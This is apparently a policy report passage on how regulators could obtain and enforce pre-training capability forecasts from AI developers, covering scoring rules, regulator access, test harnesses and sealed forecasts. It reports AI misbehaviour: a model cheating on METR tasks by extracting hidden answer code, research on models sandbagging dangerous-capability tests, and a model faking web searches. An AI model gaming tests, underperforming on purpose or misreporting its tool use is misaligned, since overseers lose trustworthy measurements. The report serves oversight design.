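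Under the quadratic rule, a developer can save money by controlling the outcome it forecasts. An honest developer expects to pay S × p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. With S at $750 million, a developer that sees a 60% chance of its model crossing the threshold expects to pay $180 million. It could save that amount by making sure that the model crosses, or that it doesn't. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events in this way. The charge tied to the cutoff doesn't have this flaw, because a developer never pays less by making a crossing more likely.

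Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied scoring rules for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, if the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can make the report with the best expected score arbitrarily close to a forecast that the expert still believes after making it. They proved that no rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes. This favors asking developers whether a model will cross a threshold over asking for a full range of possible scores.

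### Risk, luck and limited funds

These calculations assume that a developer cares only about its average result. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that the quadratic rule can fail for a forecaster that dislikes risk. With S at $750 million, a developer that honestly declares 40% pays $270 million if its model crosses and $120 million if it doesn't. If it declared 50%, it would pay $187.5 million either way, so a cautious company would declare a higher probability than it believes. A regulator could correct for this if it knew exactly how the company feels about risk, but it won't know that. The error at least leads to more precautions, since a forecast that is too high exposes nobody to a dangerous model.

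The same developer can still pay less by understating the probability if it is lucky. If it declares 20%, it pays $30 million instead of $120 million in six cases out of ten, and $480 million instead of $270 million in the other four. A company that trains one flagship model a year may not face the larger payment for some time, and the manager who chose the figure may have left by then.

The most serious limit is what a developer can pay. Suppose the company in this example has only $200 million and goes bankrupt if it owes more. If its model crosses, it loses the full $200 million whether it declared 40%, 20% or 0%. If the model doesn't cross, a lower forecast means a lower charge. The company's best declaration is therefore 0%, even if the precautions cost nothing. A regulator could address this by requiring insurance or a deposit before training. A legal cap on penalties has the same effect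 as limited funds, and the $1 million cap in California's SB 53 is far too low to outweigh a $30 million saving under any formula.

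## Could a regulator make its own forecast?

A regulator could make its own forecast, and would then not need a charge large enough to keep the developer honest. It would still need the developer's data, because the best evidence about a planned model is inside the company. Governments have tried something similar by assigning budget forecasts to offices that don't benefit from optimistic ones. Those offices have less reason for wishful thinking than finance ministries, but their forecasts can still be wrong for years.

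### Replacing, checking or buying the forecast

The regulator's forecast could replace the developer's. The developer would hand over its plans and experimental results, and the regulator's estimate would decide which duties apply. If the regulator expects the model in the invented example to solve 52 of the 100 hacking tasks, the developer has to build the hardened data center and can't save $50 million by forecasting 40. But because the forecast wasn't the developer's, the law can't fairly penalize it for an overshoot and can hold it responsible only for the information it supplied.

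Alternatively, the developer could keep filing forecasts, and the regulator could use its own estimate as a check. If the developer files 40 and the regulator gets 52, the precautions apply unless the developer can show the regulator is wrong. *Certified Safe* proposes a way to get a similar result without a second estimate. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials would examine the developer's estimates and tolerance ranges, and the regulator would probably refuse to authorize training if it couldn't verify the reasoning behind them.

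A regulator that compares its own forecast with the developer's has to decide how far apart they must be before the burden of proof shifts. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, each has a standard deviation of 10 tasks, and their errors are unrelated. The regulator's figure will then be at least 12 tasks higher about one time in five, even though both parties are honest. In practice the errors would be related, because both forecasters would start from the same small training runs. That would bring the figures closer together but make their agreement less reassuring, since neither forecaster may have foreseen a new post-training method.

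The regulator could also buy forecasts from several outside teams and pay them according to a proper scoring rule. Such a rule works better for outside teams than for the developer, because the teams don't have to pay for any precautions. The regulator should choose and pay the teams itself, since a forecaster hired by the developer has a reason to please the developer.

Another way to buy a forecast is to subsidize a prediction market, where people trade a contract that pays $1 if the model solves 50 or more tasks. A price of 35 cents implies roughly a 35% chance. But if a price under 20 cents saves the developer $50 million, the developer can afford to lose several million dollars betting the price down. Other traders could profit by betting against the developer, but only if they had good reason to think the price was wrong, and the people who know most about the model work for the developer.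 If the regulator lets those employees trade, it is paying them to trade on their employer's secrets, but if it bans them, the price will mostly reflect public guesswork.

### What the forecaster would need

The method of extrapolating from small models works only with information that developers normally keep to themselves.

| Information | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Planned compute, including compute for reinforcement learning | The forecaster doesn't know how far to extrapolate. |
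| Results and settings of the small training runs | The forecaster has no curve for this model and falls back on public trends. |
| Training data, and how it differs from the last model's | The forecaster may apply an old score curve that no longer fits. |
| Planned post-training and tools | The forecast describes an unfinished model. In the hacking example, it could be 40 tasks when the finished model will solve 47 to 53. |
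| The exact test procedure | The forecast and the result may not be comparable. |

The regulator needs the results of all the small training runs to make its own forecast. Otherwise, a developer that trained 256 small models could hand over only the handful that suggest the large model will be weak.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report much of the information a forecast needs for current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, compute, data, training objectives and techniques. Only government bodies would receive these details. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, which is not enough to forecast a score. A regulator that wanted to buy forecasts from outside teams would therefore have to bring those teams under its own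 confidentiality rules.

Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about capability forecasts, but they think evaluators may be able to track what goes into a model if developers have to report it honestly. Holding developers accountable for the data they report instead of their predictions also makes sense because it is easier to prove that data is false than that a forecast is insincere. Investigators could find an omitted training run, for instance, by comparing the developer's submission with its computer logs.

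### What regulators can demand today

The European Union has the clearest legal power to obtain such information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check whether a developer of a general-purpose model is complying. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

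The AI Office first used this power in late August 2026. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes the requests, the Office did not ask what a future model would be able to do. The Commission could probably justify asking, since developers of the most advanced models must assess systemic risks from the start of training. But it would have to state the request's legal basis and purpose, and a developer might object to a request about a model it hasn't begun to train.

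The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions this autumn to requests that the office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those questions concerned incidents in which models had broken out of containment. An alert about a model still in planning would be more useful for forecasting, but the panel would first need to know about the plans.

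Britain has more testing experience than the EU but less legal power. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, AISI was the only public authority in Europe that had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the European Commission was still meeting with the company about access. But Britain has no frontier AI law to support AISI's work, and the institute depends on developers' cooperation. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also worked through voluntary agreements, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

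In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and host "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They did not have access to the model's architecture, which a forecaster would want to know.

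OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), give them some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as partly trained models, source code and training data. Mowshowitz argues that this falls short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

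These evaluators mostly examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work. Nobody has asked them to predict the next model's test scores, although some of them now see much of the evidence they would need. They would also need advance notice of new training methods, and the AI Office has begun to consider whether they should get it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on what embedded evaluators should be able to see, and it lists such notice as an example.

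### AISI's doubling times

AISI has published trend estimates that show how a government body might forecast capabilities without a developer's private data. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and fits a curve to the best models over time. In November 2025, it estimated that this task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. In May, it reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

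The gap between the two estimates is large enough to affect planning. If the best models can complete one-hour tasks today, a doubling time of 8 months implies 2.8-hour tasks in a year, while 4.7 months implies 5.9-hour tasks. A regulator that relied on the November trend would have expected too little progress, and one that then switched to the February trend would still have expected too little.

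AISI didn't offer either curve as a forecast, and it says its fit is "not a future prediction". When it left out any single model to test the February estimate, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but a trend that fits past models steadily can still fail to predict the next one. AISI also can't say exactly how far the new models exceeded the trend, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

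We can't tell from this how well AISI would forecast a single planned model. It fitted its curve to finished models from several companies. A forecaster with one company's small-run results and post-training plans might do much better, or might do worse, because a trend in the best models averages over the luck of individual runs. The trend is most useful as a check that doesn't require confidential information. If a leading developer files a forecast score for its new flagship that is well below the trend, the regulator should ask why. Given the recent record, the regulator shouldn't accept a filing just because it is on the trend.

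### How independent budget forecasts turned out

Governments that forecast their own finances are tempted to bias those forecasts, as AI developers are. If a finance ministry predicts fast growth, the planned deficit looks smaller and the government can delay painful cuts. A legal limit on deficits can add to the temptation if the limit depends partly on forecasts, much as a capability threshold gives a developer a reason to bias its own.

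Chile limits the temptation by having independent panels estimate the country's long-run growth and the long-run price of copper, its main export. The finance ministry does the rest of the calculation, but it can't choose the two assumptions most convenient to exaggerate. An AI regulator could copy this fairly cheaply. For example, a panel could decide how much capability to add for post-training, and the developer would have to use that figure in its forecast.

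Since 2010 Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecasts that the Treasury used to make. In the US, the White House still makes its own forecasts, and the Congressional Budget Office gives Congress a separate set to compare them with. EU rules adopted in 2013 require euro-area governments to base their budgets on economic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. Endorsing a forecast takes less work than producing one but gives weaker protection, because a ministry can pick the most favorable figure that the reviewers will accept.

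Independence removes a motive for bias, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility had no political reason to be optimistic, yet it spent much of the 2010s expecting productivity growth to return towards its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, and growth repeatedly fell short of its forecasts.

An AI regulator could easily keep expecting progress to slow to its earlier rate, which would make its forecasts too low. If its forecasts are usually too low, it therefore can't conclude from that alone that developers are giving it bad data. It also has less to learn from than a budget office, which forecasts the same few quantities every year and has decades of results.

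### Staff, secrets and blame

The most obvious objection is that governments don't have enough staff. The EU added 38 staff to its AI Office when its enforcement powers began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and the office has to supervise companies ranging from startups to OpenAI. But few companies train frontier models, and they don't train new flagships often, so a small specialist team could check their forecasts, especially if the developers had to do the calculations and the team only had to find the weak assumptions. Making a forecast from scratch for every model would take far more people.

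Developers will also worry about secrets. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it, like compute or training information, is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. A regulator that collected every leading company's training plans would be an attractive target for spies. Kolt and colleagues therefore put the ability to protect sensitive information first among the qualities a government recipient needs. The regulator could avoid holding most of the material by sending its forecasters to the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already provides for a secure environment on the company's premises. The forecasters could work there and take away only their estimate and a short explanation.

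People who spend months inside a company may come to share its views or hope to work for it. Current arrangements may also give evaluators a financial reason to favor the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two companies also run a joint business group. Developers also choose their evaluators. A regulator can fix much of this by appointing the forecasters itself, paying them from a levy on the whole industry, and barring them from working for a developer for some time afterwards.

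The regulator's dependence on the developer's data is harder to fix. Ofgem had this problem with energy companies, and an AI regulator would depend on developers far more. Penalties for false data deter lies, but a developer can also decline to run an experiment that might produce an unwelcome result. The regulator would have to specify the small models and tests it wants, and require the developer to run them before training the full model. This is probably the most valuable thing it could do, whoever makes the final forecast.

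A regulator will also get some forecasts wrong, and the public may notice only the ones that were too low. If it forecasts 35 and the model solves 58, officials have let a dangerous model into an ordinary data center. If the numbers are reversed, a company has wasted $50 million, and few people outside the company will care. Officials who understand this will forecast too high, much as developers forecast too low.

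If the regulator's forecast replaces the developer's, a low one also gives the developer an excuse. A law can prevent this by letting the regulator's estimate add duties but never remove them. A developer that files a forecast of 40 then stays responsible for it, even if the regulator agreed. The developer would also need a quick way to challenge a high estimate, using results from its small training runs as evidence, so that the regulator's caution doesn't leave it with unnecessary duties.

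## How would anyone show that a forecast was wrong?

To show that a forecast was wrong, a regulator needs a test result to compare it with, and test results depend heavily on the test procedure. In 2026, different procedures gave such different scores for the same model that a forecast could have been accurate by one procedure and badly wrong by another. A forecast is therefore enforceable only if it specifies the test procedure. A developer can also influence the score, so the regulator needs independent testers with the same access to the model as the developer's staff.

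### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to figure out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its tools and memory. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Even with the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting.

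If OpenAI had forecast a score of 65% before training, the forecast would have been about 2 points too high on one harness and 35 points too low on the other. ARC Prize considers both scores valid, using the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with its maker's own features. A safety law should give more weight to the higher score, since a criminal has no reason to use the worse harness. But nobody can fully describe the best harness for a model before training it, whereas a standard harness can be fixed years ahead. A law could require a forecast for each. If a model then matched its forecast on the standard harness but far exceeded the other forecast, the developer would have predicted the model well but underestimated the tools.

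Such scores are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already objected to that harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped older moves as the history grew. When OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A low score is bad publicity, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for those settings, but a developer that had to pay for exceeding its forecast would have a reason to avoid finding them.

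### Time, tries and tools

Many models score higher if they can work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by varying how many tokens (word fragments) a model could process in each attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, nearly doubling an already generous limit added only 0.3 points. The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

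On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that very large budget didn't reveal the most they could do. Newer models also usually did better at large budgets, so testing at a limit that was high enough for a developer's last model may understate what its next one can do.

A model's score also depends on how many tries it gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points when testers told them whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points when testers didn't. A hacking test should probably give this feedback, since a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked.

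*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harness designs on a test of general office-style tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of design changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. Starace, an independent researcher, had pre-registered the experiment but had to depart from the plan. The models ran without the reasoning mode the plan called for, one design kept a different set of tools, and 348 of the 6,255 planned runs were never completed. A regulator would face similar problems, so an agreed procedure also needs a rule for spoiled runs.

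### If the model cheats

Testers also have to decide what counts as solving a task. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AISI uses a similar measure for hacking, but with an 80% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

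| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its 95% confidence interval for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The test also has few tasks long enough to measure such a capable model. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

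METR's usual rule makes sense for programming, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can write the program, but it makes less sense for hacking. Suppose the model in the invented example solves 40 tasks as intended and gets the answers to another 18 by breaking into the testing software. The developer forecast 40 and would want those 18 excluded, but they may be the most worrying results in the test. A better rule would count them if the break-in took real hacking skill, and exclude cases where the model happened to find an answer that someone had left in a file.

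### If the test is broken

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, because models had increasingly been exposed to its contents, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). A few months later it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tasks reject correct programs for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accept incomplete programs.

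The best score on this test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, so not every fault lowered scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

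Faults on this scale could easily change the outcome of a penalty case. Suppose the model solves 58 of the 100 hacking tasks, and an audit then finds that 30 tasks are faulty. If those 30 were impossible, the model solved 58 of the 70 sound tasks, or 83%. If they were so lax that every model passed them, it solved only 28 of the 70 sound tasks, or 40%, which is below the 50% threshold.

The regulator would have to correct the forecast in the same way, because the developer's small models were tested on the same faulty tasks. It could rerun the developer's calculation on the 70 sound tasks if the developer had filed its method and each small model's result on each task. The people who decide which tasks are faulty shouldn't know how the model did on them, and the developer shouldn't choose which tasks they examine, because it could pick only the ones its model solved.

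The filing should also name a reserve test for use if the main one loses more than an agreed share of its tasks. If the reserve test also loses too many, the regulator has no fair basis for charging the developer for an overshoot. It could still require precautions, because a broken test is no evidence that the model is safe.

### Writing the test into the forecast

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how testers drew them out is really a claim about a testing configuration. A forecast has the same problem. In the hacking example, a complete filing might settle these points, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

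| Choice | What the filing could say |
|---|---|
| Version | The most capable one the developer has, trained not to refuse |
| Date | At the end of post-training, then 6 and 12 months after release |
| Harness | A named public one, and the best one available on the test date |
| Run-time compute | Scores at 5 million and 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | Five per task, of which two must succeed |
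| Elicitation | Four weeks of specialist work, including further training on sample tasks |
| Cheating | Counts if it took hacking skill |
| Faulty tasks | Independent reviewers remove them, with a reserve test if they remove over 20 |
| Tester | A team that the regulator appoints and pays |

Requiring a model to succeed twice screens out lucky successes, and McFadyen and colleagues use the same rule to decide whether a model can do a task. They also recommend reporting scores over a range of run-time compute instead of at a single limit.

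The regulator should choose the benchmark and write most of this procedure, which should be the same for every developer. Setting the details before training stops both sides from arguing afterwards for whichever version gives the score they want.

### Making a low forecast come true

A developer that files a forecast of 40 can help it come true by testing weakly. It can set a low token limit, use a basic harness and stop after a few tries, without writing anything false. This is called under-elicitation, and it also happens by accident, because drawing out everything a model can do takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to full capability elicitation in only seven of twelve companies' policies. Even a serious effort shows only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating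 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats any one-time elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

The developer can also delay post-training until after the test. It might have the model tested when it solves 38 tasks, get a favorable result, and then do the reinforcement learning that takes it to 58. Or it could submit the weaker version it plans to sell and keep the stronger one for its own researchers. The law should therefore require a new test after any substantial change. It should also cover models that a company uses only internally, because a thief would rather steal the stronger version.

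Sandbagging is harder to deal with, because the model itself performs below its ability. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that frontier models can do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, and that the people who control a model can shape its scores. A developer could train a model to do this, or a model might do it in pursuit of its own goals. It can also happen by mistake, if a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only hides it. A suspiciously low score therefore doesn't prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

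*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to sandbag on certain tests, and another team had to identify which ones. After 160 hours, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

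Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test consistently restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement is poor evidence that a model was hiding something. That is a problem for a prosecutor trying to prove sandbagging, but much less of one for a regulator who only wants to know what the model can do, since a thief could give a stolen model the same training. The experiment was small, and all its sandbagging models came from one base model. Taylor and colleagues warn that performance may be harder to restore in a model that underperforms because of goals it developed itself.

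### Who tests, and with what access?

Outside testing solves only part of the problem if the developer sets the terms. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

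Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task scores zero, just like one that can't do it, but someone who stole it could train away the refusals. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that government and independent testers mostly saw only the safeguarded version. METR's evaluation suggests some progress since then, because OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one. The procedure should set a maximum refusal rate to check such labels, because Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had described as tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

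The European Union has most of the powers that such testing requires. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, it can demand access to the weights and to everything that the developer's own employees can use. It can set minimum speeds for the service, which matters for tests that run to millions of tokens. It can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the developer can't record the test questions and train its next model on them. When it appoints an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

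How hard testers should try is partly a matter of judgment. The EU's Code of Practice, as described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), calls for state-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify claiming that they meet this standard, especially if they have better access than the public does. They see no way yet to justify such a claim for harm a model might do on its own, because there is no human attacker to use as a comparison.

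Employees may know about results that outside testers never see. If a company's own researchers get the model to solve 58 tasks and it solves only 43 in the official test, only someone inside can point out the gap. A law could require developers to hand over all their internal results on the agreed test, and protect employees who report missing ones. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated whistleblower channel that allows anonymous communication (the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

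### How long does the forecast stay open?

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Suppose the best score anyone gets from the hacking model is 44 at release, 49 a year later and 58 after two years. The developer that forecast 40 has an overshoot of 4, 9 or 18 tasks, depending on when the regulator stops counting. If the regulator stops at release, the developer gains by holding improvements back for a few weeks. If it never stops, almost every forecast will eventually be too low as tools improve. The filing therefore has to give an end date, and the developer has to forecast the best score up to that date.

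A year after release seems a reasonable period for penalties. Holding back improvements for that long would be expensive, since the developer would be selling a weaker product in the meantime. The duty to protect the model should last longer. If someone gets the model to score 58 after two years, the developer needs to protect the weights better from then on, even if it owes no penalty for its forecast. Under the Code of Practice, developers are already expected to monitor models after release and to run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain time or when users get new access. Those tests could show when a full retest is needed.

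The law also needs a deadline for bringing a case. The EU's new rules include limitation periods for fines on developers of general-purpose models. For a forecast, the limitation period should start when the scoring period ends. If it started on the day the forecast was filed, months of training and a year of retests could use up much of it before anyone knew the final score.

Sometimes a customer or a company other than the model's developer raises the score. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, claims that its harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3. The company is reporting on its own product, but if the figure is even roughly right, it more than tripled the score without retraining the model.

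The Code of Practice offers a sensible way to divide responsibility. Developers who sign it accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others will combine with their model and the computing power available to run it. On that principle, a developer should answer for what its model can do with general-purpose tools that anyone can download, because it knows that such tools exist and keep improving. It should not be liable for what the model can do in a specialized system that a security firm spent a year building with its own hacking knowledge, because the test would then partly measure the firm's expertise. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction. Astra was tested in a harness that let it write and run code, and ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

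A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice a customer's dangerous tool and cut off access, but once it has published the weights, it can't withdraw them or stop anyone from training them further. A developer that plans to publish its weights should therefore have to forecast what the model could do after others train it further, and be held to that forecast for longer.

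## Does publishing forecasts and scoring them later keep developers honest?

Publishing a forecast and scoring it later stops a developer from changing its account of what it predicted, but it is a slow way to catch one that deliberately skews its forecasts slightly. A dated record makes a large miss obvious and gives investigators something to compare with internal memos. Because a developer trains so few models, though, it could lower every forecast by a few points for a decade or more before the pattern became clear in the record. The record is more useful if someone else also forecasts the same models' capabilities.

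### Sealing and opening a forecast

Scientists pre-register studies by putting their hypotheses and methods in a dated archive before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either afterwards. An AI developer would similarly file its forecast, test procedure and scoring formula before pre-training starts. It could file revisions later, but the regulator should score the first version, because the developer based its precautions on that one.

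A developer can commit to a forecast without showing it to rivals. It runs the file containing the forecast through a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or write a different file that produces the same string. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can rerun the formula and check that the strings match. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise a rival could hash every forecast from 0 to 100 tasks and see which one produces the published string.

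A developer could cheat by publishing sealed forecasts of 30, 40, 50 and 60 and opening only the one that proves most accurate. It could also leave an embarrassing forecast sealed, perhaps by saying it had cancelled the model. The regulator should therefore accept one sealed forecast per planned model and set a date for opening it, whatever happens to the model. Kolt and colleagues suggest a bond-like scheme in which developers pay a deposit and get it back for taking part in good faith. A regulator could hold such a deposit until the developer opens its forecast.

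The regulator has to read the forecast from the start, because the forecast determines the developer's duties, so sealing only hides it from everyone else. The published string still lets the public check later that the developer and the regulator didn't replace the figure.

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that before training a model, companies share its expected capability and say whether it will approach any risk threshold. They would also share the expected compute, the training dates and a description of the data. Officials could then check whether these details are consistent. For example, a forecast of modest capability would look odd next to a very long run on a huge dataset. Belfield argues that this would add little work, because companies that keep their existing safety commitments should already have such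 predictions.

### OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has come closest to doing this, though it forecast the behavior of a finished model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used another OpenAI model to count the bad replies. Their forecasts were the rates of bad replies in 20 categories, including hateful content, made-up facts and lying about the use of tools.

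The team registered its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It planned to measure the real rates from 7 to 21 days after release, and the sample came to about 700,000 conversations. After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It says no one on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The revision changed the predicted rates but not the categories, hypotheses or scoring rule.

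If *p* is the predicted rate of a misbehavior and testers find it in K of N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

Lower is better. This is a proper scoring rule.

The team had registered three hypotheses.

1. The forecasts would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, so the hypothesis failed.
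2. The forecasts would beat estimates from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. They did better in 6 of the 9 categories where the team could make the comparison, and on average.
3. No new kind of misbehavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies. The team found none, which fits the hypothesis, though this relies on the audit catching any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

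After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in its registered figures. It had miscalculated the estimates from the usual tests, and it had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes made the forecasts look worse. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were no better than the alternative.

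| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against the usual tests |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, revised after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The second hypothesis would have failed with the March forecasts and passed easily with the April ones. Williams and colleagues don't call the final result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. There is no sign that anyone cheated, but a developer facing a penalty would have a strong incentive to find improvements like these after filing. The registration lets readers see how much the changes mattered. The copying mistake is also a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster do the scoring.

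The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Its forecast for made-up facts was only 2.5 times too low, but it hurt the average score more because that behavior is much more common. A regulator that uses this rule should score rare but serious behaviors separately, because otherwise a developer could be badly wrong about them with little effect on its average score.

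These results don't measure how well anyone can forecast before training, because the team had the finished model and could run it. OpenAI's earlier forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores are better evidence of that. The 2026 study is useful as an example of a large developer fixing its hypotheses and scoring rule in advance, then publishing a result that went against it. The developer did so voluntarily, and no precautions depended on the result.

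### How many forecasts would it take?

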